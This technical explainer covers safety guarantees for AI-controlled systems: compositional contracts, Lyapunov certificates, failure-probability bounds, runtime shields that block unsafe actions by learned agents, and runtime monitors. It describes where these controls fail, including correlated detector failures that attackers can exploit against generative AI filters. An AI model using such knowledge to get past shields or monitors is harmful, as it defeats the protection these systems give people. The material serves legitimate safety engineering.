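In the braking example the dependencies run one way, from the sensor to the controller to the brakes, but many control systems contain loops. Suppose the sensor is accurate only up to 20 metres per second, because images blur at higher speeds, and the controller keeps the car below that speed only if the sensor is accurate. Each assumption follows from the other component's guarantee, but both contracts also hold for a car travelling at 35 metres per second with an inaccurate sensor. The simplest assume-guarantee rule avoids this problem by requiring one of the two components to meet its contract without assuming anything about the other. It therefore does not support circular reasoning, as *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes.

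Suppose two valves are joined by a rod, so that they are always in the same position. Each valve is guaranteed to be shut if the other is shut, but both could be open. This is the smallest case in which guarantees about the parts don't add up to a guarantee about the whole.

Adding a delay makes the argument valid. Suppose instead that each valve copies the position the other had one second earlier, and that both are shut at second 0. If both are shut at second $t$, both are shut at second $t+1$, so by induction they stay shut forever. The same argument works for the car if it starts below 20 metres per second and an accurate reading at one step ensures a permitted speed at the next.

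This works for safety properties in the technical sense, which state that something bad never happens. If such a property fails, there is a first moment when it fails. Every component's assumption held until then, so by its contract no component can be the first to fail. The argument does not work for claims that something good eventually happens. Suppose two programs each send a message only after receiving the other's. Both meet the contract "if the other eventually sends, so do I", but both may wait forever. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which verifies how computer networks choose their routes, traces the use of induction over time to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981. The paper's method includes the time $t$ explicitly in the assumptions, so nobody has to choose an order in which to verify the components.

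Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, build the delay into their definition of a component. They work with Moore machines, whose output depends only on their current state, while the input affects only the next state. For a machine in state $s$ that receives input $i$, moves to state $s'$ and shows output $o$, the contract consists of two implications:

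$$\text{safe}(s) \wedge A(i) \Rightarrow \text{safe}(s'), \qquad\qquad \text{safe}(s) \Rightarrow G(o).$$

One component's input can therefore affect another component one step later at the earliest. Capucci and Myers prove that if every machine meets its contract, and the diagram connecting them passes a check like the two conditions at the start of this section, the connected system also meets its contract. A second rule extends a certificate for a coarse model to any more detailed system that the model correctly simulates.

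### Composing Lyapunov functions

Whether a physical system is stable often depends on how strongly its components disturb one another, which yes-or-no contracts cannot express. Engineers usually prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state of the system a number that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. The number must fall whenever the system moves on its own. For a marble sinking through honey to the bottom of a bowl, the marble's height above the bottom works as a Lyapunov function. Finding such a function proves that the system settles down, so engineers don't have to solve its equations. Ammann hopes to train certificates of this kind for power grids.

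A component in a larger system also receives disturbances from outside. Take a machine whose deviation $x$ from its target follows $\dot{x} = -x + a$, where $a$ is the disturbance, and let $V = x^2$. Since $2xa \leq x^2 + a^2$,

$$\dot{V} = -2x^2 + 2xa \ \leq\ a^2 - V.$$

So $V$ falls whenever it is larger than $a^2$, which gives a numerical contract. If the disturbance never exceeds 1, the deviation will eventually settle to at most about 1.

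Now let this machine disturb a second one, with $\dot{y} = -y + x$ and $W = y^2$. The same calculation gives $\dot{W} \leq V - W$. Neither function certifies the pair, but the combination $2V + W$ does:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(2V + W) \ \leq\ 2a^2 - 2V + V - W \ =\ 2a^2 - V - W.$$

The first machine's deviation dies down fast enough to make up for the disturbance it causes in the second. In a loop, this may fail. Let $\dot{x} = -x + 2y$ and $\dot{y} = -y + 2x$. Each machine is stable on its own and has a Lyapunov function. But if both start with the same deviation, then $\dot{x} = x$ and $\dot{y} = y$, so the deviations grow exponentially. With a factor of ½ instead of 2, the loop is stable.

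Capucci and Myers apply the same rule to such calculations as to their yes-or-no contracts. The assumption becomes a bound on the size of the input, the guarantee becomes a bound on the output, and a quantity they call slack measures how much of a component's natural decay the connections use up. The certificate for the whole system proves stability only if some decay is left. They show how to connect two systems in sequence this way. The framework is mathematical, with no experiments, and they leave practical tools to later work. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency funded both researchers, and the result is directly relevant to its aims, because finding one Lyapunov function for a large system is usually much harder than finding several for its parts.

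### Adding and multiplying failure probabilities

Often a component meets its contract only with some probability. If component $i$ fails with probability at most $\delta_i$, and the system can fail only when at least one component does, then

$$P(\text{system fails}) \ \leq\ \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n.$$

This *union bound* holds however the failures are related, so it is safe to use, but it is often too pessimistic. It becomes useless when the sum reaches 1. For example, if a sensor fails in at most one of 1,000 readings and takes ten readings a second, the sum over an hour is 36.

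Multiplying the probabilities of success can give a stronger guarantee than the union bound. This is valid if the stages are independent, or under the weaker condition that each stage's bound holds from every state in which the previous stage can succeed. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, used this condition to steer a simulated agent through nine rooms with random disturbances. Their earlier method could not certify any policy for the whole journey, so they split it into shorter trips, trained a neural network for each, and proved a lower bound on its probability of success from every point in its starting area. The best verified route had three stages with bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these guarantees about a 33% chance of completing the journey, which is still low but well above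 the 8.3% that the union bound would give.

Multiplying failure probabilities is more tempting, and more dangerous, when components are redundant. Dalrymple and colleagues consider two detectors that each fail with probability at most $1/n$. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most $1/n^2$, so two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million. Their examples are cameras and radar in a car, and several models that look for malicious inputs to a generative AI system.

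Suppose half of each detector's failures happen in dense fog, which blinds both. Fog then causes a joint failure in one of 2,000 cases, 500 times as often as both would fail if their failures were independent. If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the best available bound on both failing together is still $1/1{,}000$, so the second detector has not improved the guarantee. Sensors that rely on different physics are less likely to share a weakness. Language models trained on similar text may well share weaknesses, and an attacker will search for inputs that get past all of them.

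A component's failure rate also depends on the rest of the system. If engineers measured a detector's error rate on daytime images taken near the middle of the lane, the rate may not apply to a car whose controller lets it drift to the side. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* therefore requires probabilistic guarantees to keep their assumptions about input data, models and statistics when engineers combine the guarantees.

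### Components that nobody can specify

All of these rules need a contract for each component. This is a problem for perception software such as the pedestrian detector, because nobody can formally define its correct behaviour. In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, recommends starting from the whole system. For example, one can easily write down the requirement that a car always stay more than a distance $\Delta$ from any object, without referring to the neural network's inputs or outputs.

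Engineers can then work backwards from this requirement to what the network must get right, which may be much less than perfect accuracy. Seshia describes tests of a braking system in which the network misclassified several images. One mistake was harmless and another was hazardous, but a test of the network alone would count both as errors.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues automatically derived such a contract for an experimental system that steers aircraft along a taxiway, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). A 24-layer neural network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and how far it has turned away from the line's direction, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The plane must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned more than 35 degrees from its direction.

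The researchers left the camera and the network out and modelled only the controller and the plane's motion. In the coarsest version, they divided both the position and the heading into three ranges, so the network has nine possible outputs. Then they proceeded as follows:

1. They checked that the plane stays safe if every estimate is correct, which rules out errors in the controller itself.
2. They let the estimates be arbitrary and found all the ways in which the plane could then violate a requirement.
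3. From each violation, an algorithm worked backwards to the estimates that made it unavoidable.
4. The algorithm removed those estimates. What remained was the *weakest assumption*, which allows exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the plane safe.

The model of the controller and the plane had 99 states, and the assumption had only seven. The researchers extracted requirements for individual images from a more detailed version of the assumption, which also refers to the plane's true position. For example, if the plane is on the right side of the taxiway and pointing right, three of the nine outputs are acceptable because they all make the controller turn left, even though two of them are wrong. The derived contract specifies what counts as a good estimate for this plane and this controller, without defining what a taxiway looks like.

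The algorithm derives the assumption, but somebody still has to show that the network meets it. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a proof infeasible, because it would need a model of the camera and of every light condition as well as the network. They propose to check the network's outputs against the assumption while the plane is moving, and to abort if they violate it. Using error rates from 11,108 images, they calculated that the probability of at least one violation approaches 1 as the journey gets longer. This holds for both versions of the network they examined, though the probability rises more slowly for the more accurate one. The plane would be safe but would eventually stop. The monitor also receives only the network's estimates, so it relies on the model for the plane's actual position after each command. A gust of wind that the model leaves out could make the monitor wrong.

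A *perception contract* starts from what the network actually does, whereas the weakest assumption, as *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) points out, takes no account of the actual perception component. For each true state, the contract gives a set of outputs that the network might produce. This set must contain the network's real output, and the controller must keep the system safe for every output in the set. The second condition can be proved, but researchers generally have only data to support the first.

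Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, show how much depends on the data. They simulated a cruise control that follows other cars by camera, and collected 45 scenarios in which perception errors led to a safety violation. Their correction takes each output of the perception network, estimates the set of true states that could have produced it, and has the controller act on the most dangerous one. It preserved safety in 33 of the 45 scenarios and lengthened trips by only 2.8% on average. They suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the estimated sets did not always contain the true state, a condition that had not been proved.

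*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveyed the assumptions behind guarantees for cyber-physical systems, which are physical machines controlled by software. It found assumptions about perception behind fewer safety guarantees than one would expect, given the accidents that perception errors cause, and it rarely found explicit assumptions about neural networks.

### When a verified part makes the whole safer

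Suppose a car's perception fails in one of every 1,000 dangerous situations, and its controller and brakes each fail in one of every 100,000. Adding these rates gives a union bound of 0.00102 on the probability that the car fails in such a situation. A perfect proof of the controller lowers the bound to 0.00101, an improvement of about 1%. The controller will now respond correctly to every reading it receives, but the car can still fail when a reading is false. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from perception, so the money for the proof would have been better spent on a second sensor with different weaknesses.

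Verifying a part helps the whole system far more when that part limits what another part's failure can do than when the proof only removes a few rare bugs from the part itself. The seL4 kernel did this on the HACMS vehicles, where it confined the attackers to the camera's partition. The median in Vin and colleagues' car does something similar on a small scale. It is trivial to verify, and in good conditions it makes the camera's errors irrelevant. In both cases the proof reduces what the rest of the system has to get right.

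A verified part can make the whole system safe only if it stands between the unreliable component and the harm, and if its own assumptions do not depend on that component. A braking controller with its own radar could meet both conditions, but one that gets all its information from an unreliable camera fails the second, however good its proof is.

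## How can a small model keep an unverified AI within safe limits?

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system has to predict where the aircraft is heading and how sharply it can climb, but it doesn't need a model of the pilot.

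A shield does the same job for an AI instead of a pilot. It must determine whether the system can still avoid the hazard after each action. As in the example of the car that must not hit the vehicle in front, the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect this, including the billions of parameters inside the AI. The work of building a shield therefore grows only with the specification and a rough description of the surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof gets no harder as the AI becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it after changing the AI. By contrast, proving bounds on a neural network's outputs gets harder as the network becomes more complex, and the proof has to be repeated when the network changes.

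### Building a shield from a game

A shield has to look ahead and keep the system out of states where harm can no longer be avoided, as well as block actions that cause harm at once. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, worked out how to do this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent discovers by trial and error which actions bring reward. In their running example, the agent opens and closes the valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank, and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The construction has five steps:

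1. A program translates the specification into a *safety automaton*, a small machine that reads what happens each second and enters an error state as soon as something breaks a rule. For the tank, it has to keep track of how long ago the valve moved.
2. Engineers write an *abstraction* of the environment, a second automaton that describes what the tank can do. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The abstraction contains nothing about energy use, which the agent has to learn for itself.
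3. The program combines the two automata into a *safety game*. Each second, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system picks an action. The system loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state. The game for the tank has 602 states.
4. The program computes the *winning region* $W$, the states from which the system can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the states that are not errors and deletes any state where the environment has a move that leaves the system no action leading back into the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to delete.
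5. While the agent is running, a filter permits exactly the actions that lead into the winning region.

If $g$ is the current state of the game, $l$ the latest observation and $\delta$ the rule that gives the next state, the filter is

$$\text{permitted}(g, l) = \{\, a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W \,\}.$$

For the tank, this shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres in that time, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank. Once the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because a closed valve could let 3 litres drain away before it may open again.

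The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can replace any unsafe action the agent chooses. The second method also works on a finished system that was not designed for a shield. But a shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, because an agent whose mistakes are always corrected may never learn to avoid them.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and interferes minimally. Correctness means that as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, the system never violates the specification, whatever the agent does, and the agent always has at least one permitted action. This follows by induction, because the system starts in the winning region and every permitted action keeps it there. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with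 everything observed so far, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. A more lenient shield would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment that the abstraction allows. A vague abstraction allows many bad environments, so the shield still has to block many actions that would be harmless in the real one.

The system wins the game if the environment does something that the abstraction forbids, because the system only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. A violation can therefore happen only after the environment has departed from the abstraction, and Alshiekh and colleagues remark that such a departure in the field proves the abstraction incorrect. If the shielded tank overflows and the shield's code is correct, engineers can conclude that the tank did something they had ruled out, perhaps because a new pump delivers 3 litres a second.

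In experiments, computing the shields took at most a few seconds. A simulated car with a shield never crashed, while one without was still crashing at the end of its training. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the agent saw only the screen images. The shield needed only the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of rescued divers to make the submarine surface in time, and the agent scored as well as before. These conditions were favourable, because the *Seaquest* shield read its inputs directly from the simulator and the abstractions for two robot mazes were exact.

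### A car that may still accelerate

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the whole shield fits into one inequality. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $T$ the time between two decisions, $a$ its greatest acceleration and $b$ the least deceleration that full braking provides. The shield permits the AI to accelerate if the car could do so for one full period and still stop within the free distance $d$:

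$$vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b} \ \leq\ d.$$

The first two terms add up to the distance covered during the period, and the last is the stopping distance from the new speed. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), uses the same equations of motion for simulated cars.

Take a car at 10 m/s that accelerates by at most 2 m/s², decides every 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² or more. It needs $1 + 0.01 + 10.2^2/10 \approx 11.4$ metres. The same calculation gives the distance for other actions:

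| Action during the next 0.1 seconds | Free distance needed |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 11.4 m |
| Hold the speed | 11.0 m |
| Brake fully | 10.0 m |

With 11.2 metres left, the shield blocks acceleration but lets the AI hold its speed. With 10.5 metres left, the AI has to brake. Below 10 metres, no action is guaranteed to stop the car in time, so the shield keeps the car out of that situation. It permits an action only if the distance left afterwards is at least the stopping distance from the new speed, so full braking is still enough at the next decision and at every one after that.

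The shield has to intervene earlier when decisions are further apart. If the car decides every 0.5 seconds, it needs 17.35 metres before it may accelerate, almost 6 metres more than with the faster shield. The inequality doesn't depend on the AI's design, but $b$ and $d$ are assumptions about the road and the sensors, and the guarantee holds only while the brakes deliver 5 m/s².

### Checking a way out instead of the whole journey

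The plan in the inequality is to accelerate once, then brake until the car stops. Simplex, a control-system design from the 1990s, puts such a plan in a separate component. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the traditional form, in which an advanced controller normally runs the system and a decision module determines when a *backup controller* takes over. Engineers certify the backup controller and the decision module in advance. The advanced controller can be anything, including a neural network.

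The decision module checks only that the AI's next action leads to a *recoverable state*, one from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe. Proving that the AI will always be safe would take far more work. Verifying an hour of driving by a neural network would require knowing every image it might see and how it would respond to each, whereas checking a tenth of a second of driving and the emergency stop that might follow requires only the model of the car.

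A backup manoeuvre can also remove the need to compute the winning region. Hobbs and colleagues note that when engineers cannot describe the full set of safe states but have a backup manoeuvre, they can define the safe states as those from which the manoeuvre works. This gives the AI less freedom, because it rules out states from which only some other manoeuvre would work. If the backup can only brake, a state in which the car is too close to stop counts as unrecoverable, even if the car could still steer around the obstacle.

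In traditional Simplex, someone still has to prove that the backup controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, explain that there is a standard method for this when the system's equations and limits are linear, but no direct one otherwise. Their black-box version drops the proof. At every step:

1. The AI proposes a command.
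2. The backup controller, which may be another unverified neural network, proposes a sequence that begins with this command and ends in something the system can safely keep doing, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence or, if there are random disturbances, computes all the states that it could lead to.
4. If all of them are acceptable, the decision module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If not, it carries out the next command of the sequence it stored earlier.

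The system therefore always has a plan that has passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the AI and the backup controller propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A bad backup controller only causes the decision module to reject more of the AI's commands. If a check takes too long, the system continues with the stored plan. Mehmood and colleagues also give conditions under which the system never overrides the AI. The AI's commands must all be recoverable, and the backup controller and decision module must find a safe plan whenever there is one.

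They tested the design in simulations where groups of F-16s, steered by neural networks, had to cross a circle from all sides. Two aircraft collided without Simplex, but with it, 15 aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and ended up flying in a pattern like a roundabout.

The last command of the backup plan must still keep the system safe indefinitely. A parked car or a landed drone can stay where it is, but an aeroplane in flight can't stop. For a group of aeroplanes, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that do not cross, which gives a human time to step in. This is safe indefinitely only in a model that ignores fuel. Whether stopping is a good backup for a car also depends on where it is, since stopping is safe in a car park but questionable in the fast lane of a motorway.

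Black-box Simplex also depends on the model as much as any other shield, since the decision module checks each plan by simulating it. Mehmood and colleagues do not find this overly burdensome, because conventional control theory needs an accurate model too. The comparison is fair, but the design only saves engineers one proof, and their main assumption is still that the model is accurate. Hobbs and colleagues advise against relying on such a mechanism alone. They see it as a way to add confidence, and they still want some reason to trust the main controller.

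### When every action carries some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that might lead to harm, however unlikely the harm is. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, in a simulated drone-delivery task, such a shield permitted only 21% of the choices of an agent that had learned to pursue reward without regard to safety. To block fewer actions, one may prefer to allow a small probability of harm. The natural model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions and, for each action in each state, a probability for every possible next state.

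A shield can judge each action separately and block any that is much riskier than the safest alternative, but the small risks it permits add up. If each permitted action carries a 1% risk of a crash, the probability of a crash over 100 such actions is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

A fixed limit on the risk of each action at least gives a formula for the total. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, consider a shield that permits an action only if the agent could afterwards keep the probability of harm, within a certain number of steps, at or below $\lambda$. They prove that the probability of harm over $n$ steps is then at most

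$$1 - (1 - \lambda)^n,$$

provided that the system starts in a safe state and never runs out of permitted actions. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $n = 30$, the bound is 96%, which is correct and nearly useless. To guarantee a total of 1% over 30 steps, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.0003.

Heck and colleagues show that the local method can perform badly in practice. In one of their tasks, managing a device's power supply, they set a 1% limit on the probability of reaching a bad state. A shield based on the risk each action added blocked nothing, and the probability stayed at 48%.

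A better shield would keep track of how much of the allowed risk the agent has already used. But Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce the limit in every case and leave every acceptable agent alone. Their proof uses a tiny MDP, which one can picture as a coin toss sending a robot down either the left or the right road. Each road has a safe lane and a ledge where the robot is certain to fall. The limit on the probability of falling is 50%, so an agent that uses the ledge on either road and the safe lane on the other is acceptable, but an agent that uses both ledges is not, because it always falls.

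Suppose the robot is on the left road and heads for the ledge. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the robot would have done on the right road, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield blocks the ledge, it interferes with an acceptable agent. If it permits the ledge on the left, it must block the one on the right, and then it interferes with the other acceptable agent. The difficulty disappears only when the limit is zero, which is why classical shields can have both properties.

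Heck and colleagues therefore offer several compromises. Their *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on every path it did not take. This shield never interferes with an acceptable agent, but it can let an unacceptable one through. The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as unsafely as possible on those paths. It always keeps the agent within the limit, but in the experiments it permitted no more than the classical shield did.

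The most useful shields are built from records of what the agent has tried to do. The construction starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through the recorded choices one by one. It adds each choice to the permitted list if an agent behaving as badly as the longer list allows would still stay within the limit. For the robot, if the left ledge comes first in the records, the shield permits it and refuses the right one. Every shield built this way provably keeps any agent within the limit.

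The construction can also run while the agent is working, as long as the shield changes only between episodes. If the shield changed during an episode, it could permit the left ledge whenever the robot was on the left road and the right ledge whenever it was on the right. Each shield would be safe by itself, but the robot would always fall.

With a limit of 20%, the drone-delivery results for the reward-seeking agent were as follows:

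| Shield | Probability of reaching a bad state | Choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 21% |
| Local, by added risk | 24% | 100% |
| Built from records | 20% | 66% |
| Built during operation | 16% | 54% |

The gain depends heavily on the limit and the agent. At a limit of 5%, the shield built from records permitted only 26% of the same agent's choices. It was no more permissive than the classical shield for an agent that acted at random. The method seems practical for models of moderate size. On the largest model, with about 87,000 states, the shield that kept learning during operation handled about 900 decisions a second.

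These guarantees assume that the engineers know every probability in the MDP exactly. Other shields work with a range for each probability, or estimate the probabilities as they go. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, updates its model every 1,000 episodes.

### When the shield cannot be sure of the state

All the shields described so far receive the true state of the system. In a real vehicle, they often have to rely on a neural network's estimate from camera images. If the estimated distance to an obstacle is 40 metres but the real distance is 8, even a perfect shield will permit the car to accelerate.

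Scarbro and colleagues deal with this by having the network produce a set of possible states for each image. Their method, *conformal prediction*, uses labelled images that the network did not see during training to work out how many of its candidate answers the set must include to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This doesn't require a model of the camera or the light. The shield then permits an action only if it would permit it in every state in the set. For example, if the set includes an aeroplane being on the centre line and being to the left of it, the action must be safe in both cases.

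They tested it on the taxiing task that Păsăreanu and colleagues had studied, using a small simulated robot instead of a plane, 5,500 images, and 15 possible combinations of position and heading. They calculated the probability that the robot would leave the taxiway or turn too far within 30 steps. This probability was generally lower with the conformal shield than with a shield that relied on the network's single best guess. With 95% sets, the robot also completed more journeys. At 99% or more, the sets became so large that often no action was safe in every state they contained. The robot then failed less often, mainly because it got stuck.

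The 95% guarantee applies only to new images that are *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source. The researchers collected the labelled images by placing the robot at random, but a shielded robot spends its time in the states the shield steers it towards. They say that they have not proved a safety guarantee for imperfect perception, either for single actions or for whole journeys, and their formula for the total risk covers only perfect perception. Even where the 95% holds, it applies to each image separately. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 30 sets on a journey contained the true state would be about 21%. Many of the misses would be harmless, but the 95% is still not the probability that the whole journey is safe.

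### What shields cost

Cano Córdoba's driving experiments illustrate the trade-offs of using a small model. In one of them, two cars approach a junction in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, and the shield controls one of them. Cano Córdoba rounded distances to 2 metres and speeds to 1 m/s to make the safety game small enough to solve. For safety, the model also overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking. The shield prevented collisions in all the scenarios tested.

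The shield assumed at every moment that the other driver would do the worst possible thing. When information about the other car arrived up to 1.5 seconds late, the shield braked earlier and for longer. It also kept switching on and off, because the worst case it had prepared for did not happen. The delay raised the time needed to compute the shield from 1.5 seconds to almost three minutes. In a simpler game, a robot had to collect treasure without bumping into a child, and its average score fell from 50 to 30 as the delay grew. Cano Córdoba worries that users will lose trust in a system that seems needlessly careful, and doubts whether worst-case shields are viable for driving.

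A shield that allows a little risk can be less disruptive. Cano Córdoba compared a probabilistic shield with an automatic emergency brake on a self-parking car in 20 simulated scenes with pedestrians. The car braked about a quarter less with the shield alone than with the emergency brake alone, and the ride was noticeably smoother. However, the results varied a lot from scene to scene, and the car braked more with both systems on than with either alone.

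A shield can also run out of permitted actions. The theorem of Alshiekh and colleagues rules this out, but only for a single shield in an environment that fits its abstraction. In CARLA, rounding errors occasionally put the car in a state where the shield had no safe action, though no collision followed. The parking system used a separate shield for each pedestrian, to keep the models small, and permitted only the actions that every shield allowed. Even if each shield always has a safe action, the shields may have none in common. For example, accelerating could be the only way to avoid one pedestrian and braking the only way to avoid another. Cano Córdoba did not encounter such a case, since braking hard is nearly always safe at parking speeds, but at higher speeds one would want a proof that the shields always share a safe action.

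Building the model probably takes the most work. For the parking system, Cano Córdoba ran a detailed simulation of the car at many speeds and pedal positions, and built the MDP from the results. The model draws each pedestrian's speed at random at every time step, with different spreads for adults, children and the elderly. The pedestrians have no inertia, so one who is running left can be running right a moment later. Choosing how finely to round the distances took trial and error, and every new application needs this sort of work again. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of shielding. They also argue that it is unavoidable wherever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, which seems right.

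Software can take over some of the work. Users of the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) don't have to write or inspect the model. But the demonstrations take place in simulated grid worlds, such as one with lava to avoid or an opponent to escape, and the rules of these worlds are already in source code, unlike those of a car park. A model that nobody has inspected may also leave out something any driver would notice, and Cano Córdoba's shields have no defined behaviour in a situation that the model treats as impossible.

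## How can a system detect that its assumptions no longer hold?

The braking shield keeps a car safe only while full braking slows it by at least 5 m/s every second, and the shield does not check this. On an icy road, the car may crash even though the proof is still valid. A *runtime monitor* compares what happens during operation with the specification or the model, so that the system can react when the two disagree.

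The guarantees discussed here have the form "if $A$, then $P$". A proof establishes the implication, which then needs no monitoring, but it can't establish that $A$ holds on a particular road on a particular afternoon. The monitor tests this. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has worked at Anthropic, objects that monitoring would be pointless if one truly had a guarantee. That would be right for an unconditional guarantee. The objection still has some force here, because a monitor doesn't make the guarantee unconditional. It replaces the assumption "the road is never icy" with "if the road is icy, the monitor detects it while the car can still stop", which is weaker but can also be false.

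### From a safety proof to a runtime check

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a check from the model that engineers used in the safety proof. This check detects problems earlier than monitoring the safety property itself. For example, an alarm that sounds when a water tank overflows comes too late to prevent the overflow.

Their running example is a tank with a maximum level $M$. At least once every $T$ seconds, a controller measures the level $x$ and chooses a flow $f$, which is positive when the tank is filling. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate $f$, and the controller may choose any flow from $-1$ to $(M - x)/T$. The largest permitted inflow would make the tank exactly full after $T$ seconds, so in the model it never overflows. The method then has five steps:

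1. Engineers describe one round of control and physics as a program $\alpha$. They use a theorem prover to show that the system is safe after every run of any number of rounds, written $\text{start} \rightarrow [\alpha^*]\,\text{safe}$.
2. ModelPlex turns the problem round. It takes two successive measurements, $x$ and $x^+$, and writes down the claim that *at least one* run of the model leads from the first to the second: $\langle \alpha \rangle\,(x = x^+)$.
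3. This formula still contains a differential equation and free choices, which would take too long to work through during operation. The theorem prover therefore simplifies it in advance. It solves the equation and proves whatever is always true. What it cannot prove in advance remains as arithmetic on the measured values.
4. During operation, the monitor inserts the measurements and evaluates the arithmetic.
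5. If the result is false, a backup controller takes over.

For the tank, with $t$ for the time since the last measurement, the remaining arithmetic is

$$-1 \leq f \leq \frac{M - x}{T}, \qquad x^+ = x + f t, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq T, \qquad x \geq 0, \qquad x^+ \geq 0.$$

The first condition concerns the controller's choice, the second compares the new level with the model's prediction, and the third checks that the controller ran on time. The simplified formula is never more lenient than the original, so it cannot accept a change that the model could not have produced. It may be stricter, so it can cause a needless alarm.

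Suppose the tank can hold 1 litre, contains 0.4 litres, and fills at 0.1 litres per second for 2 seconds. The next reading has to be 0.6 litres. A reading of 0.7 litres fails the check, which means only that the proof no longer applies. The tank is in no immediate danger of overflowing.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates this with a bouncing ball. The proof shows that the ball never rises above its starting height, but it assumes, to simplify the notation, that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The monitor for this model therefore requires the ball to leave the ground exactly as fast as it arrived. Any real ball fails this check, which exposes the false assumption. But a real ball also stays below its starting height, and a more general proof could have covered it, so the right response to frequent alarms is often to fix the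 model.

### What a passed check guarantees

Mitsch and Platzer distinguish three monitors, and prove a different theorem about each:

| Monitor | When it runs | What follows if the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | After the controller has chosen, but before anything moves | The proof covers this choice, so the system stays safe if the physics then follows the model |
| Model monitor | At the next measurement | The system is safe at this measurement, if it started in a permitted state and has passed every check since |
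| Prediction monitor | Before anything moves | The system stays safe until the next check, if reality stays within a stated distance of the model |

The controller monitor works much like a shield, but the model monitor can check physical behavior only after it happens. Its theorem covers the present and the past, and gives no guarantee about the next two seconds if the physics changes during that time.

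A simulation of the one-litre tank shows the difference between the controller monitor and the model monitor. The controller ran every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds it commanded too much inflow, so the controller monitor rejected the command and had the tank drained instead. At 12 seconds, an unexpected extra inflow of 0.05 litres per second began. The controller's commands were still acceptable, so the controller monitor did not intervene. The model monitor detected the discrepancy at 14 seconds, when the tank contained 0.1 litres more than expected. The tank still had enough room for the backup action to prevent an overflow.

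This was partly luck. With 0.4 litres in the tank, the model permits an inflow of up to 0.3 litres per second, which would make the tank exactly full at the next check. At that rate, the extra 0.05 would have made it overflow before then. A prediction monitor accounts for this disturbance. If engineers know that it never exceeds 0.05 litres per second, the monitor permits an inflow of only 0.25, so the tank is at worst exactly full at the next check.

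Someone has to supply the bound that the prediction monitor needs. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no controller can guarantee safety if the real system might deviate from the model by an arbitrarily large amount between two measurements. Without a bound, their monitors still detect deviations at each measurement, but the backup controller's response is then only best-effort.

### Noisy sensors and slow drift

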